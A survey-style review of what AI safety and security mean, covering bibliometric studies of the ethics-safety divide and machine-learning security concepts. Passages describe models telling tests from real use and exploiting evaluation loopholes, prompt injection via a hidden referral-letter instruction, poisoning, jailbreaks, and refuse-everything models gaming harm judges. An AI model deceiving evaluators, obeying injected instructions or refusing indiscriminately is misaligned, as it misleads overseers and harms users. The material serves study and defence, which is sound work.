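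Khlaaf would begin earlier, by writing down the conditions the car is designed for. If these exclude snow, the company needs a way to keep the car off snowy roads, however good its vision is. The size of the fleet matters too. *Science of Safe AI* points out that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of cars that all make the same mistake.

Deception is central to the catastrophe conception of safety because a model could deceive the tests that developers rely on to find dangerous abilities before release. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this problem to Volkswagen cars designed to cheat emissions tests, and warn that training could produce similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Even the 2016 office robot might hide from people so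 that they could not point out new messes. Dobbe's position implies that a model is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody uses it, but deception would undermine the evidence people need to decide whether to use it.

### Why define safety narrowly?

Defining AI safety narrowly can give researchers problems they know how to work on. They can measure whether a robot breaks fewer vases, but a goal as broad as "reduce harm from AI" gives a doctoral student little idea of where to start.

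A narrow definition can also protect work that would otherwise get little attention. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that companies have some incentive to make systems fairly robust, but little to prepare for rare events outside their experience. Regulators usually act after a disaster, which is too late if the disaster is large enough. In 2020, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length, so the subject probably did need specialists.

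Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that researchers can still prioritize catastrophic risks under a broad definition, as long as they justify this by how much harm the work is likely to prevent compared with other safety work. They also worry that if the field covered only catastrophic risks, whether research counted as safety could depend on how it was framed. Two teams could run the same experiments on a present-day chatbot, and only the one that mentioned future superintelligence would be doing safety research. A company could also exploit the narrow definition by talking about distant disasters while resisting rules on its current products.

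The worry about introductions is convincing, but the claim about fair competition is weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a research community that ranked projects by the harm they can be expected to prevent would prevent more harm than one with a narrower focus, which is close to true by definition. Real funders would have to compare a measured number of rejected job applicants with a disputed probability of extinction, and they might choose whichever is easier to count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that catastrophic risks would not rank above other harms, but they don't offer a calculation.

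### Why define it widely?

The main moral argument for a wide definition is that AI is already harming people. A self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a woman rejected by a hiring model may lose a year's income. A definition of "safety" that treats neither harm as serious enough to count doesn't match what most people mean by the word.

The practical argument is that safety engineers already know a great deal. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes six decades of experience with safety cases in industries such as nuclear power, defence and car-making. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Anyone writing one for the hospital chatbot would have to say who uses it, what could go wrong, and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

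People who favour a narrower field can accept that present harms matter and still doubt that one field should deal with all of them. A specialist in employment law may be better able to fix the hiring model than someone who studies deceptive machines. Supporters of a narrower field can also question how well older methods transfer to machine learning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that methods for electromechanical equipment did not solve the new problems that software raised, and they expect software methods to fall short for machine learning. Engineers can often trace a fault in an ordinary program to a few lines of code, which is much harder with a neural network.

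Khlaaf agrees that some established methods fail. Techniques for predicting when a part will wear out don't suit software, whose failures come from its design. She recommends methods that examine the whole system, but these need a defined use, and a general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses. Dobbe accepts this limit and suggests that many safety-critical services should use simpler models instead. That is sensible for a hospital, but it doesn't help a government worried about what someone else's general-purpose model could do.

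The wide definition is better for the field as a whole, because it matches ordinary usage and keeps problems with the same technical cause together. Specialists in catastrophe can use a more precise name, as Critch and Krueger did. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name. That seems too strict, since cancer researchers have their own conferences without implying that heart disease isn't a medical problem.

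## How far research on ethics and research on safety have separated

Papers on AI ethics and papers on AI safety rarely discuss each other's subject, but many of the people who write them have worked on both. Three teams have measured the gap by sorting published papers into two groups. The gap looks very wide in their headline figures, partly because of how they sorted the papers.

### Who writes with whom

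Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, asked how often ethics and safety researchers write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the four general ones, several for language research, and AIES, FAccT and SaTML. They searched these papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "racial bias". They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

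Roytburg and Miller also used the terms to classify each paper, dividing the number of safety terms in it by the number of terms from both lists. A score of 1 meant a safety paper, 0 an ethics paper, and anything in between a mixed paper. This produced 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. They scored authors in the same way, using all of each person's papers in the collection.

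Their main measure is homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself, calculated as the share of co-author links that join two people in the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla study safety and have all written papers with one another, which makes three links. Dan, Eve and Farid study ethics. Dan has written with Eve, and Eve with Farid, which adds two links. Carla and Dan have also written together, which adds one link between the groups. Five of the six links are within a group, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%.

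In the real network, 83.1% of co-authorships are within the same group. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the share would be about 50% for two groups of similar size if everybody chose co-authors at random. But Roytburg and Miller almost never got such a high figure when they shuffled the group labels.

### The authors in the middle

Roytburg and Miller conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This is hard to believe given their own table. They drew the network from the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. Of these, 27% had a pure safety score, 22% a pure ethics score, and 51% a mixed score.

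If the small network also includes Gita, who has worked on both subjects and written papers with Ana, Ben, Dan and Eve, it has ten links. Only five of them join two specialists in the same subject, so homophily falls to 50%. Leaving Gita out of the calculation keeps it at 83%. Putting her in the safety group, because slightly more of her work is on safety, gives 70%.

The paper doesn't explain what happened to people like Gita, but its other figures are a strong clue. Among links that involve a safety author, 73.5% go to another safety author, and the figure for ethics is 68.2%. Suppose every link is within safety, within ethics or between the two. Then for each link between the two groups, there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The share of links within a group is therefore (2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%, which matches the published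 figure exactly.

That leaves no room for a mixed category, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed authors, who are half of the network, or assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only the specialists. If they assigned them, many of the people they call exclusively focused have worked on both subjects.

The 51% figure also has a weakness, because a single stray word can get an author counted as mixed. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which could easily appear in a paper about biased hiring software. Still, other evidence also suggests that the two fields overlap. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, 77 of the 93 safety and ethics researchers identified with more than one area of research, although the areas listed were broader than "safety" and "ethics". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI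 Aren't Binary*, argue that the two communities overlap and that describing them as two camps is inaccurate. They worry that this could encourage an us-versus-them conflict.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two fields. They found that 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors.

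Their figures on distance are also weaker evidence of separation than they first appear. Co-author chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, but they connect only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs. An ethics researcher is slightly more likely to have a short chain to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, which suggests that ethics is loosely connected internally as well as separate from safety.

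### What papers do with the other field

Researchers can work on both ethics and safety without discussing them together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for discussion of the two together in 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers came from AIES and FAccT. The 1,780 safety papers came from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, and from a list of laboratories and researchers known for safety work.

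A language model scored each paper on engagement, meaning how directly the paper deals with the tensions between ethics and safety research, and on integration, meaning how far it brings their concerns together. Each paper falls into one of four modes, depending on whether each score is high or low.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation: trying to discredit the other field | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
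| Disengagement: offering no real discussion of it | Low | Low | 96% | 95% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence: acknowledging it but working separately | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging: facing disagreements and seeking common ground | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were scored as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores don't measure intent. A researcher who proves a theorem about private data has no particular reason to discuss machines that escape human control. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for two neighbouring fields whose researchers get on well. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mentioned the other field, though usually in passing.

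The scoring is also shaky. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 random papers from the disengaged group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. For example, two judges who each put 95% of papers in the same category at random will agree on about 90% of them. Kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the actual rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

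Agreement with the model was mediocre, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores when they found its reasons persuasive. That raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not an independent check, because the two had seen the model's answers. The sample of disengaged papers was also small. An error rate of 5% among such papers would mean that about 170 more papers engage with the other field, doubling the number found.

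Among the 163 papers in the rare modes, ethics and safety research overlap most often on questions of values. About 31% of the critical bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. A typical example takes a safety technique for training a model on human preferences and examines whose preferences the model should learn.

None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness to attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. This gap matters because technical safeguards can cause the harms that ethics researchers study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite an observation by Weidinger and colleagues that methods for reducing toxic speech have biased language models against marginalised groups. An engineer who tests a filter only against attackers would miss that bias.

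### Safety overtakes ethics

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined whether AI safety research deals with racism against Black people. They collected 69,344 papers from the 2020 to 2025 main programmes of ten conferences, and analysed the 69,290 that had a usable abstract. One language model screened the titles and abstracts, and a second confirmed and described the papers that passed.

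The researchers defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put work on making narrower models robust and explaining them in a separate "reliability" class. By this definition, the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between 5% and 7% because the conferences were growing too.

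Safety's lead of 69 papers over ethics in 2025 is too small to rely on. When Silva and Oduro repeated the confirmation step on a sample with a different model, the two models gave the same result for 85% of papers, with a kappa of only 0.46. Safety's lead at the machine-learning and language conferences, 1,255 papers to 836, is much more reliable. The two groups are most likely to meet at these conferences, which publish 97% of the safety papers and two thirds of the ethics papers.

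The two groups use different evidence:

| Share of papers that... | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| analyse the inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| use evidence from systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Silva and Oduro's definitions account for some of the gap in the last row. They did not count "harmful content" or catastrophic risk as a mention of harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could be recorded as not mentioning such harm. They also put most work on social bias in language models into the ethics class, which removed from the safety class many of the papers most likely to mention a social group.

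Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about dangerous capabilities, biological risks, deceptive models or methods for controlling untrusted models. Silva and Oduro find this surprising, since preventing catastrophe is the field's public justification. The count is probably too low. Each paper was assigned only one main subject, so a study of a model's inner workings would count as interpretability even if its author hoped to catch a deceptive model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also note that the newest safety research often appears in preprints and blog posts, which Silva and Oduro did not collect. But even several times as many papers would be a small share of the total, 72% of which is interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training.

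Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none of them named Black communities. Silva and Oduro accept that their definitions partly produce this result, so they also checked the language of all 254 papers that focused on race, whichever class those papers were in. Only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Several others found that toxicity filters or alignment training harmed speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem. Ethics papers rarely named Black communities either, with only 1.8% doing so.

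Silva and Oduro conclude that whether researchers treat a harm as catastrophe or bias depends on "whose harm is at stake" rather than on its severity. Their evidence shows that researchers classify racial harm as an ethics problem, but not why. A researcher might call a faulty filter an ethics problem simply because others have published on the subject at FAccT.

### Why the counts disagree

The two largest collections are almost the same size, which is a coincidence.

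| | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers searched | 102,329 | Chosen by source | 69,290 |
| Ethics papers | 2,959 | 1,770 | 4,226 |
| Safety papers | 2,874 | 1,780 | 2,182 |
| Mixed papers | 609 | No such group | No such group |
| Total | 6,442 | 3,550 | 6,408 |
| Safety share | 45% | 50% | 34% |

The even split in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection does not measure the size of either field, because it depends on which conferences and laboratories they chose. The other two teams covered the same years and many of the same conferences, but they found different shares of safety papers, largely because they defined safety differently.

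Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers across the two collections and compared the labels. They gave the ethics label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had put under ethics, but gave the safety label to only 27% of those Roytburg and Miller had put under safety. They classed another 31% of those safety papers as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two teams broadly agree on what ethics research is but disagree about most of what counts as safety research.

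The 83.1% may partly reflect differences in subject matter. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the separation comes from disputes over long-term risk and the usefulness of ethics. If most of their safety papers are about problems such as helping an image classifier cope with unusual photographs, though, much of the distance they measured is between ordinary engineers and specialists in fairness. The two groups may not write papers together simply because they work on different problems, even if they have no opinion about long-term risk.

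Work on both subjects together has grown quickly whether the definition is broad or narrow. Roytburg and Miller's combined total rose from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. The definition matters more for a single year's count, which it can easily halve or double. The AI Index found 641 papers on "security and safety" at six conferences in 2025, half of Silva and Oduro's figure for safety alone at ten conferences.

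### Why safety researchers seldom study people

Only about one in a hundred of the safety papers Silva and Oduro examined studied people, and Bo and colleagues offer some reasons. They asked researchers to rate methods for investigating four dangers, including the loss of human skills, biased decisions and human extinction. The methods included some with human participants, such as testing a remedy with users, and some without, such as building an automated benchmark.

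Researchers who study AI in its social setting rated methods with participants 0.74 points more useful than methods without them when a danger was both serious and current. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for future dangers. Together these estimates imply that technical researchers have almost no preference when considering a serious future danger, such as extinction. That is reasonable for extinction, which nobody can study in a trial, but harder to justify in research on chatbots that people already use.

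Money and time are the most obvious obstacles to human studies. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people work with AI that would have cost about $300,000. But every group reported these obstacles to a similar degree, so they do not explain why technical researchers value human studies less than people who study AI in its social setting do. Uncertainty about methods and a preference for existing data may explain some of the difference, because both held back technical and governance researchers more than those who study AI in its social setting.

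Supervisors and colleagues also discourage this work. One doctoral student described trying to "shoehorn in" the topics that mattered while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A theorist avoided human studies because she thought colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". Other objections were about the quality of the studies. Companies update models so often that a slow study may describe a version no longer in use, and several interviewees thought existing trials were badly designed.

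Researchers in every group said they would like to do more human research. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", or satisfying that wish with token participants. They recruited mainly through a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring ethics and safety research together, so the gap between the groups may be wider than they found.

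### Does long-term risk distract from present harm?

Some ethics researchers think safety research does damage as well as ignoring them. They argue that talk of extinction draws limited talent, money and attention towards disasters that may never happen, while AI is already harming people, many of them from groups that have long faced discrimination. On this view, those people have to wait for help until somebody has dealt with the speculative danger, which Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice".

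The argument reached a wide audience in 2023, when the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". As *Big bang, low bar* recounts, they wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into claims about cause and effect. Critics say that such talk increases hype and investment, and that it leads companies to steer public debate towards the future. For each claim, the researchers ask whether the effect is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether the effect takes attention away from present harms. They point out that companies have recently shown a lot of concern about immediate harms,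 which can damage their brands. But they accept that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could be a distraction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, while a control group saw none. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but these participants still worried more about immediate harms.

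One result did fit the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about bias and misinformation. They can't show the effect of years of such headlines, or the effect on research grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, and leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding and the attention of regulators.

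Silva and Oduro's counts offer a rough test of whether safety research has crowded out ethics research. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled in five years and their share of all papers held steady, which counts against crowding out. Their share fell to 4.2% at the machine-learning and language conferences, however, and nobody knows how fast ethics research would have grown without competition. But very few of the new safety papers were about catastrophe. If anything crowded out ethics at those conferences, it was mostly work on jailbreaks, alignment training and how models work internally, much of which concerns present-day systems.

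The argument that safety draws attention away from ethics is stronger when it is about officials, because their meeting time is limited. A meeting about engineered viruses leaves a minister less time to discuss hiring software. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned, left bias to other bodies in its 2026 edition.

Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, as saying that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Someone who believes this and thinks extinction is fairly likely should want to move resources away from present harms. Experiments on distraction can't settle whether that would be right, because the answer depends on how likely extinction is and how much weight to give people who are suffering now.

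### Can an engineer use ethics research?

Ethics research, in turn, is criticized for giving engineers little they can apply. Roytburg and Miller describe this as a worry about scope. Critiques of whole social systems produce recommendations that are hard to express in code. An engineer who agrees with a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may still not know which part of a model to change.

Much ethics research is technical and produces practical tools. More than two thirds of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's collection used automated metrics, and the two largest subjects were fairness and privacy, for which researchers have produced many algorithms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list other practical products of ethics research, including bias audits, datasheets that describe where training data came from, and model cards that explain what a model is for and how well it works.

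The complaint fits some work better. Silva and Oduro classed 313 papers as mainly about philosophical foundations and 194 as mainly about participation and power, together 12% of the ethics papers. Even these may be useful to people other than engineers. Managers deciding whether a chatbot should replace a hospital's telephone line need advice, and no change to the model will answer their question. Safety research also includes abstract work, such as the mathematical theory of what an agent is, and few people think it worthless because a programmer can't use it yet.

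Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics and safety papers that engaged with the other field raised discrimination as a risk more often than papers that didn't, but offered a method for measuring or reducing unfairness less often. None of the differences was statistically significant on its own, though they ran in the same direction in all three rare modes.

As a practical remedy, Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared benchmark that requires a model both to resist jailbreaks and to meet a standard of fairness between groups. A model would fail if its filter blocked attackers but also blocked harmless messages in African American English, and its developer would know what to fix.

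## What security means in machine-learning research

Researchers can check whether a message filter is fair by comparing its average error rates for two groups of speakers. To check whether it is secure, they have to consider an attacker who studies the filter, finds the one kind of message it gets wrong and sends only messages of that kind.

### Assets, attackers and threat models

Security researchers begin with an asset, which is anything worth protecting. The hospital's assets include patients' records and the power to approve prescriptions. An adversary is a person who wants to steal, alter or disable an asset, and a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the adversary do it. The hospital chatbot's vulnerability was that it followed instructions hidden in a referral letter.

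No system is secure against everybody, so researchers state a threat model, which describes the attackers they are considering and what those attackers can do. The hospital might reasonably plan for a patient who can upload letters, but not for a foreign spy who has bribed its IT manager. Researchers judge the system against the strongest attacker the threat model allows. If patients can upload a thousand letters, the hospital can't assume that a forger will stop after one. A month without a forged prescription is also weak evidence of security, because perhaps nobody tried to forge one.

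*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives several reasons for testing models against adversaries, including the risk of a real attack and the chance to learn how machine and human decision-making differ. A model can beat people at a task and still do no better than random guessing when an adversary slightly changes the inputs. Adversarial robustness, the ability to behave correctly on such inputs, is therefore a separate measure of progress from ordinary performance.

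Machine-learning systems are harder to defend than most software because they work with probabilities. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that a defender often can't tell an attack from new but legitimate activity. For example, an email provider that sees many odd spellings may not know whether they come from spammers or from teenagers using slang.

### When 99% is not enough

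Suppose the hospital installs a filter that stops 99% of attempts to forge a prescription. An attacker who can try 500 times can still expect about five successes, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. That chance passes 50% after 69 attempts. To keep the risk over 500 attempts down to 1%, the filter would have to let through no more than about one attempt in 50,000.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. If the filter always treats the same letter the same way, sending one letter 500 times is no better than sending it once. But attackers learn from their failures, and can reuse or sell whatever works. The hospital can lock an account after five failed attempts, which cuts the chance of success to 4.9% per account. An attacker with 100 accounts can still make 500 attempts, so the filter's value depends partly on how hard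 it is to open an account.

Machine-learning researchers usually report averages. For an image classifier f, ordinary accuracy is the share of images x for which f(x) is the correct label. Robust accuracy is the share for which f(x + δ) is correct for every change δ that the threat model allows, so it is an average over images that uses the worst case for each image. Researchers can rarely try every change, so they estimate robust accuracy using the strongest attack they know, and a better attack may lower the estimate later.

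Averages also mislead people who use machine learning to detect attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common faults in every one. One of the ten is choosing a measure that hides how rare attacks are. If a detector screens 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless messages, catches 99 of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless messages, just over half its alarms are false. It still classifies 99% of all messages correctly, about the same share as a detector that never raises an alarm.

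### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) defines security as ensuring the three properties that computer security traditionally protects. Confidentiality means only people with permission can see information. Integrity means nobody can change information, or a system's behaviour, without permission. Availability means people entitled to use a system can do so when they need it.

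| Property | Attack | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Data extraction | To recover material the model learned from |
| Confidentiality | Membership inference | To find out whether a particular record was in the training data |
| Confidentiality | Model theft | To get a copy of a model that somebody else paid to develop |
| Integrity | Poisoning | To change a model's behaviour by corrupting its training data |
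| Integrity | Evasion | To make a finished model give a wrong answer |
| Integrity | Prompt injection | To turn a model against its user or operator |
| Availability | Overload | To stop other people from using the system |

Some attacks fit more than one row. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes an older scheme in which causing so many errors that the system becomes useless also counts as an attack on availability. Under that scheme, poisoning a spam filter to let one advert through violates integrity, while poisoning it to block nearly all mail violates availability. Researchers disagree about where jailbreaks belong.

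### From spam filters to agents

Spam filters were among the first learning systems with determined opponents, because spammers earn money from every message that gets through. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace research on fooling these filters back to 2004. Around 2013, researchers found that they could also make image-recognition neural networks mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

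Researchers turned this weakness into a precise problem. In a common threat model, the attacker can change every pixel's brightness by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers can then compare two defences by their accuracy against the same attacker. But after a decade of work, even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) explain in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* that the first defences worked against known attacks but failed once attackers took the defence into account. Researchers then developed certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee. For example, a certificate might prove that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer for an image. These defences often make a model less accurate or require a larger one.

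Chatbots brought jailbreaks and, from 2022, prompt injections. Agents can do more harm when misled, because they can spend money or send email. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) recommends applying four old rules of computer security to agents. An agent that books a train to Leeds should have permission to buy that ticket and nothing else ("least privilege"). Another program should check every action the agent takes ("complete mediation"), and there should be several layers of protection in case one fails ("defense-in-depth"). The precautions must also be tolerable, or people will switch them off ("psychological acceptability"). These rules are attractive because they limit the damage even if nobody can make the model robust.

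Until 2023, researchers published work on machine-learning security mainly at general machine-learning conferences and at security conferences, where it was a small specialism. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021 and found that 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. They presented the paper in February 2023 in Raleigh, North Carolina, at the first meeting of SaTML, which gave the subject its own conference.

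### Protecting the model, its users or everyone else

AI security can mean protecting the model, its users or society. A competitor might copy the model, or a saboteur might poison it. Users can be harmed when, for example, an email assistant follows a stranger's hidden instructions. Society needs protection from people who use a working model to run scams or break into computers. Even a perfectly guarded model can be dangerous in this way, because the criminal may be a legitimate user.

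Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, survey attacks on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt for many purposes. They sort attacks by whether each one starts from data or from a model, and which of the two it affects:

- **Data to data:** recovering encrypted material, or removing a watermark that shows who owns an image or text.
- **Data to model:** poisoning, jailbreaks, and further training that makes a model harmful.
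- **Model to data:** reconstructing training data, or finding out whose records it contained.
- **Model to model:** copying a model.

Most of this concerns protecting models and data, including the privacy of people whose records were used in training. The survey only partly covers protecting society, through jailbreaks and harmful training. It covers protecting users even less, since its four classes of attack don't include prompt injection. They also leave out overload. Wang and Luan chose not to emphasise classic adversarial examples because other surveys cover them.

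The survey is most useful on how attacks affect one another. Poisoning a model can make it easier to find out whose records were in the training data, and an attacker who has copied a model can use the copy to recover some of that data. A backdoor, however, can make a model harder to copy. A company that assigns each attack to a separate team could miss these connections.

Some researchers also use AI to defend other computer systems. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) divides research on agents into securing the agents themselves and using them for cybersecurity. A bank that has an agent watch its network for intruders is using the agent for cybersecurity, but may not have secured the agent itself.

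### Real attackers and academic ones

At a July 2022 seminar on machine-learning security at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, several participants from industry said that "real attackers guess". Researchers who study attacks often compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would affect the model's output. This usually requires access to the model's internals, which few criminals have.

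Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then got data from a security company that uses machine learning to detect phishing sites, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and the few others that the researchers examined used decades-old tricks.

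This evidence would miss a page that fooled the detector completely, because such a page would not have been among the uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove what real attackers do. Their criticism of the research is better supported. Of the 88 papers, 78 considered only deep learning, the technique behind large neural networks. Facebook's spam detection system, by contrast, had several layers that combined machine learning with other methods. A spammer had to get past all of them, and few events reached the layer where deep learning was most useful.

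Only three of the papers gave an attack's cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's labour. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, or how many times the attacker has to try an input on the model. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last, so an attacker with little time might prefer the third-placed team's method.

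Other researchers have made similar complaints. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks described as real and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, so it was unclear who else would want to. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, object that researchers often study a model in isolation, although companies use it as part of a larger system. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft.

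Supporters of the research can cite real attacks. Mink and colleagues report that attackers poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, and fooled the face recognition of the Chinese payments company Ant Group to impersonate its customers. These cases show that criminals attack learning systems, but not that they compute gradients to do it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by trial and error. If so, testing against gradient-based attacks is a reasonable precaution, but it may lead defenders to spend money stopping attacks that nobody would bother to make.

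In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on systems that detect network intruders, repeated the original observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It cited earlier work for this and didn't report a new search for cases.

Research on agents has a similar gap. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian compared 59 papers with 21 agent systems in use and 26 security plugins. They found that companies don't use the protections researchers prefer and instead use ones that researchers rarely study. They want more research on how people take part in an agent's security decisions. Users get tired of approving every step, but they can't control an agent that never asks them.

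People outside universities are also helping to set the research agenda. Gekker and colleagues drew up a preliminary list of 60 possible AI security projects after interviewing five of the 30 people they had invited: two government officials, one person from industry and two from non-profit organisations.

### Harder problems and weaker tests

In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (ICML 2026), Rando and colleagues at Anthropic and ETH Zurich argue that the problems in adversarial machine learning have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

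An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces the wrong label. Success is harder to define for a jailbreak, which aims to make a model produce something harmful, because "harmful" has no formal definition. For example, if a chatbot repeats an offensive sentence because a user asked it to, that hardly shows a flaw. Researchers also now assume a more powerful attacker, who can type anything and sometimes retrain the model.

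Making a model forget is one example of how much the goals have changed. Researchers once wanted to remove the influence of a single record, and they could compare the result with a model trained without it. Now they may want to remove all of a model's information about biological weapons while keeping the rest of its information about biology, although nobody can say exactly where the boundary between the two lies.

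In earlier work on images, automated searches found the most damaging changes to an image. For language models, Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than programs do, so a defence that stops every automated attack may still fail against a patient human attacker.

Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. These judges often count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. A model can also pass every test by refusing every request, which makes it useless. Unannounced updates to closed models make results even harder to compare.

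Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have stopped working on toy versions of them. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, but they answer that an attacker can break a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones. A third is that companies can surround a model with layers of protection. Rando and colleagues agree that this helps users but worry that complicated, secret defences prevent outsiders from finding weaknesses.

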